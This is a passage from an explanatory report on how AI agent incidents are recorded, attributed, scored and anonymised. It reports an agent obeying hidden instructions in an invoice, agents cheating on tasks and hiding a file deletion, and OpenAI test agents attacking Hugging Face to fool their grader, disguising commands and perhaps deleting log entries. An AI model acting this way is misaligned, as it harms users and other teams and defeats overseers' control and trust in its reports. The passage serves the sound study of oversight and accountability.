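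Some designs create this link deliberately. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete, tamper-evident record of what agents do on their own computers. In Zhang's system, only a person can create an agent, each agent must declare its creator, and the log lists either a person or an agent as the actor behind each action. In version B, where hidden text in an invoice caused the emails, the log would list the agent as the sender and the bookkeeper as its creator. This is fairer to her than a log that puts every email under her login. The log would still identify her, so she could invoke her right to erasure. It might not convince a suspicious client, because Zhang's design doesn't protect the log from someone with full control of the computer, and the bookkeeper has full control of her own laptop.

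### What the record is attached to

The 400 emails could go on the record of the model, the agent built on it, whoever runs that agent, or the account that logged in.

| Record attached to | What it can explain | What makes it out of date | Whether it identifies a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Habits the model picked up in training | A new version | Hardly ever |
| Deployment (the model with its instructions and tools) | Faults in how someone assembled the agent | Any change to the model, instructions or tools | Sometimes, if one person uses it |
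| Operator | How carefully a person or company sets up and supervises agents | A change in the operator's habits | Yes, if the operator is a freelancer |
| Account | Whose login the agent used | A new owner, or a stolen password | Nearly always |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds, which helps with this choice. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. In version B, the invoice was a contextual factor, the lack of a filter for hidden instructions was a system factor, and the agent made a cognitive error when it treated the invoice's text as an order. All three belong on the records of the model and the deployment,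 but a log organised by account puts the whole episode under the bookkeeper's name.

A record of an AI agent or incident needs the exact version, the date and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation), because a product can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became excessively flattering, so a favorable record from March would have misled anyone choosing it at the end of April. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked useful, had combined to cause the problem. In May, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up a political topic in unrelated conversations after someone changed its system prompt.

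### How much versions differ

In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has a separate report for each model release. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

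| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two Opus models show how quickly a record can go out of date. A buyer who judged Opus 5.5 by the record of Opus 5 would expect more than three times as much cheating as Gray Swan measured. The figures are imprecise, but even the top of the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 (1.2% to 7.8%) is far below 14.1%. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be due to chance. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

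A low cheating rate doesn't make a model safe in other ways. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to hidden instructions of the kind that fooled the agent in version B. A client worried about doctored invoices would need a test for hidden instructions instead. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from a second, official tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

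An employer can only infer the present risk of someone with a criminal record from how long they have gone without reoffending, but a tester can run a new model version through all 25 scenarios before anyone deploys it. A fixed waiting period therefore makes little sense for a model that its developer has retrained and someone else has retested. Incidents from real use still matter, because an agent may face situations that no tester thought of.

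### Scores that fade

Online marketplaces where agents sell their services need something simpler than a full incident history. Most proposals use a reputation score, but a single score can mislead clients badly. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, imagine a client who needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. Agent α has done 500 debugging tasks, and automated tests confirmed a 92% success rate. Agent β has done 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate, and 30 security audits that human experts checked, with an 85% success rate. Agent α gets the higher combined score, even though there is far better evidence that β can do this job.

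Chishti and colleagues would give each agent a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Each entry records the task, the outcome, the date, how the checker tested the work and how reliable that kind of test is. Expert review counts more than an automated scan, and recent work counts more than old work. Another field lists later disputes, reversals and penalties, where a marketplace could record that the invoice was to blame in version B. The marketplace could then demand a larger deposit from α or turn it down for the audit.

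The proposal is a design that nobody has tested, and it doesn't specify how fast old entries should fade. A common method is to update the score each month with a *forgetting factor*, λ, between 0 and 1. If x_t is the share of an agent's tasks in month t on which it cheated, the new score is

`S_t = λ × S_(t−1) + (1 − λ) × x_t`

Each month that passes multiplies the weight of every older entry by λ. An entry has lost half its weight after h months, when λ^h = 1/2, so the half-life is

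`h = ln 2 / (−ln λ)`

The half-life is about 6.6 months (0.693 / 0.105) at λ = 0.9, 13.5 months at λ = 0.95 and 3.1 months at λ = 0.8. At λ = 0.9, an entry has 8% of its original weight after two years. An entry in a score like this has no expiry date, unlike a strike that expires after 90 days.

Fading old records at a steady rate suits habits that change gradually, but an agent's behavior can change abruptly when its operator switches models. If an agent had run on Opus 5 for years and its cheating rate at work matched Gray Swan's tests, its score would be 14.1%. If its operator then switched it to Opus 5.5, the score t months later would be 4.1 + 10 × 0.9^t, which is still 6.9% after a year, well above the true rate of 4.1%. Switching from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 would be more dangerous, because after a month the score would be only 5.1% while the agent was cheating on 14.1% of its tasks.

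A marketplace should start a new score when the model changes. The entries that Chishti and colleagues describe have no field for the model version, so an agent could change models and keep its cards. But if every update wiped the record, an operator could erase a bad score by making a trivial update. The marketplace can prevent this by also keeping a record for the operator that continues through every update.

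### Starting again under a new name

An operator can escape even that record by abandoning the account and opening another. This *whitewashing* also undermines chatbot bans. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) analyses how it harms other people. In the paper's model, strangers interact repeatedly, each can cooperate or cheat, and anyone can take a new name for free. A marketplace then can't treat newcomers better than known cheats, because every known cheat would come back as a newcomer. In the best stable arrangement, all newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment at first.

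If a cheat gains $300 and a new name is free, the marketplace could pay every newcomer $10 less than the normal rate for each of their first 30 jobs. Cheating and starting again would then gain nothing. But each honest newcomer would also lose $300, even if the policy deterred all cheating. Friedman and Resnick suggested that a trusted authority could instead give each person one identifier that they can't replace and that the authority can't link to their real name. A platform could then recognise the bookkeeper if she returned, without knowing who she was.

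Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply this idea to AI agents that trade on blockchains, where creating a new identity can be cheap. Their model gives a reputation two parts, a rating and the amount of experience behind it, because a perfect rating from three jobs should attract less business than one from 3,000. At each point, the agent can work honestly and keep its reputation, or take some of the money that clients have entrusted to it and restart from a penalised position. In simplified form, taking the money pays when

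`G > (K − R) + c + s`

G is the amount it can take, K is the value of its future business if it stays honest, R is the value of that business after a restart, c is the direct cost of restarting, and s is any deposit it forfeits.

Suppose an agent could take $20,000 by cheating. Its future business is worth $30,000 under its present name, or $15,000 if it restarts under a new name, which costs $1,000. Cheating would therefore cost it $16,000, leaving it $4,000 ahead. A $5,000 deposit, forfeited if it cheats, would raise the loss to $21,000 and make honesty the better choice. A marketplace could get the same result without a deposit by checking who is behind each new account, if that reduced the value of a restart to $5,000.

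A better reputation makes honesty more valuable, but it also brings in more money to steal. Gatta and colleagues therefore doubt that reputation alone is always enough. But deposits make honest work more expensive and can reduce an honest agent's effort.

The penalised position in the model can mean either a new name or the old name with a ruined rating. A cheat will choose whichever is worth more, so once the old name is worth less than a new one, further bad ratings add no penalty. This is a reason to let bad ratings fade. If an operator could repair the old name in a year but would need two to build up a new one, it has reason to keep the old name, and clients can still see what happened.

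The model assumes that the agent weighs future profits. An operator who collects the money probably does, but a language model that cheats on a task may not consider future customers at all. A bad record affects the language model mainly by leading its developer to retrain it and buyers to choose another.

### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, shows how much investigators can reconstruct when a company keeps detailed records. METR received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board. It also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written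 reasoning.

METR used the messages to estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning helped to explain why they joined. Many had received impossible tasks and wanted to fool the program that graded them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. A list of logins and file transfers would have revealed the break-in but probably not the motive, which a developer needs to know to prevent the next attack.

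The records also had gaps. On 6 July OpenAI had replaced the system that hosted an earlier message board, which erased the messages on it. METR saw only one transcript from before that date. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised one command as another, though METR found only small, obvious cases. METR could not rule out that agents had deleted some entries.

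Early signs appeared well before the attack. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), OpenAI staff had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. If OpenAI had deleted test transcripts after 30 days, those from late May would have been gone before the attack began. Keeping them for six months would have left enough time to connect the message board use to the attack.

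Investigators may also need the originals for much longer to check earlier conclusions. METR couldn't read everything itself and relied heavily on AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart. A later team with better tools could correct such mistakes only if the transcripts still existed. The Decoder reports that METR also wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour. This would require developers to keep a copy of a model after withdrawing it from use.

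These are strong reasons to keep the records of a serious incident for years, but they apply less to everyday use. The Hugging Face transcripts came from tests, so the investigators could follow agents under invented names such as PHASEONE10841. A transcript from the bookkeeper's agent would contain her customers' names and balances. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what an incident report should include from what companies should keep for investigators who ask. A company could publish the cause of the 400 emails, keep the full transcript private, and remove the customers' names from it once the customers have their money back.

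### How aviation removes names

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which records mistakes in American aviation without names. It runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying. The FAA chose an outside body because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

A report goes through these steps:

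1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker describes what went wrong and gives a name and contact details on a separate part of the form.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person with questions.
3. NASA returns the part with the name, stamped with the date, as proof that the person filed a report.
4. The public database carries the account without the person's name or employer. It gives the month instead of the day and a six-hour block instead of the exact time, and it often includes the type of aircraft.

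Anyone studying a faulty cockpit display needs to know the type of aircraft but not the pilot's name. Similarly, a record of an AI incident can keep the model version, tools and instructions but leave out the user. Recording only approximate times is just as useful, because an exact time can reveal whose agent it was.

The FAA generally can't use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record a finding, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person meets four conditions:

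1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

In version B, the bookkeeper would easily meet the first condition, and a rule like this would give her a reason to report the invoice quickly. In version A, she probably wouldn't meet it, because she switched off the approval step on purpose, even though she didn't intend to send false demands. Even someone who qualifies is protected only from the regulator's penalty, so customers could still sue for their money.

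Anonymous reports have limits. After returning the reporter's name, NASA can't easily ask more questions, and the people harmed can't use the database to find out who was responsible. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often something happens. A confidential system for AI would therefore work best as a supplement to the accountability logs.

### Public lists of incidents and sanctions

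Public lists of AI failures differ a great deal in whom they name and how they handle corrections.

| List | Whom it names | What supports an entry | Correction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Nobody | One person's account, which NASA does not verify | NASA removes names before publication |
| AI Incident Database | Developers, deployers and sometimes people harmed | Published allegations | Editors judge whether a person's name adds anything |
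| Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* | Lawyers, by surname in a typical entry | Court decisions | The court's own decision stays public whatever the list does |
| Reward Hacking in the Wild | Authors of posts, whom readers may be able to trace from the quotations | Unverified posts by users | Anyone quoted can ask for removal |
| Gray Swan | Developers and their models | The company's own tests | A way to report errors, and a public list of changes |

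*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports into categories and rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe and about 41% as having caused no real damage. According to the list, nobody has verified the reports, so it is better for finding kinds of failure than for judging a developer.

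Its offer to remove quotations is generous, since most of the people it quotes are probably complaining about an agent and have done nothing wrong. But they have to ask by opening an issue on GitHub, which other people can normally read, so someone who wanted less attention could end up with a second public page. Taking requests at a private email address would solve this.

The list of lawyers is harder to anonymise usefully. Charlotin could replace a surname with the case number and keep the invented citations and the penalty, the parts other lawyers need to learn from. Anyone who looked up the case would still find the name, but a client searching for the lawyer would no longer find the list. In Europe, the reasoning in the banned athletes' case would favour removing the surname once a suspension has ended.

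The AI Incident Database's editors already consider whether a name helps readers understand an event. They should reconsider after a few years, because a lawyer who was central to the news in 2026 may by then be one of hundreds who made the same mistake. They have less reason to remove the AI model's name, because a model has no career to rebuild and researchers need to know the version to compare it with later ones. But if a single developer published a small model under their own name, the editors would have to consider that person too.
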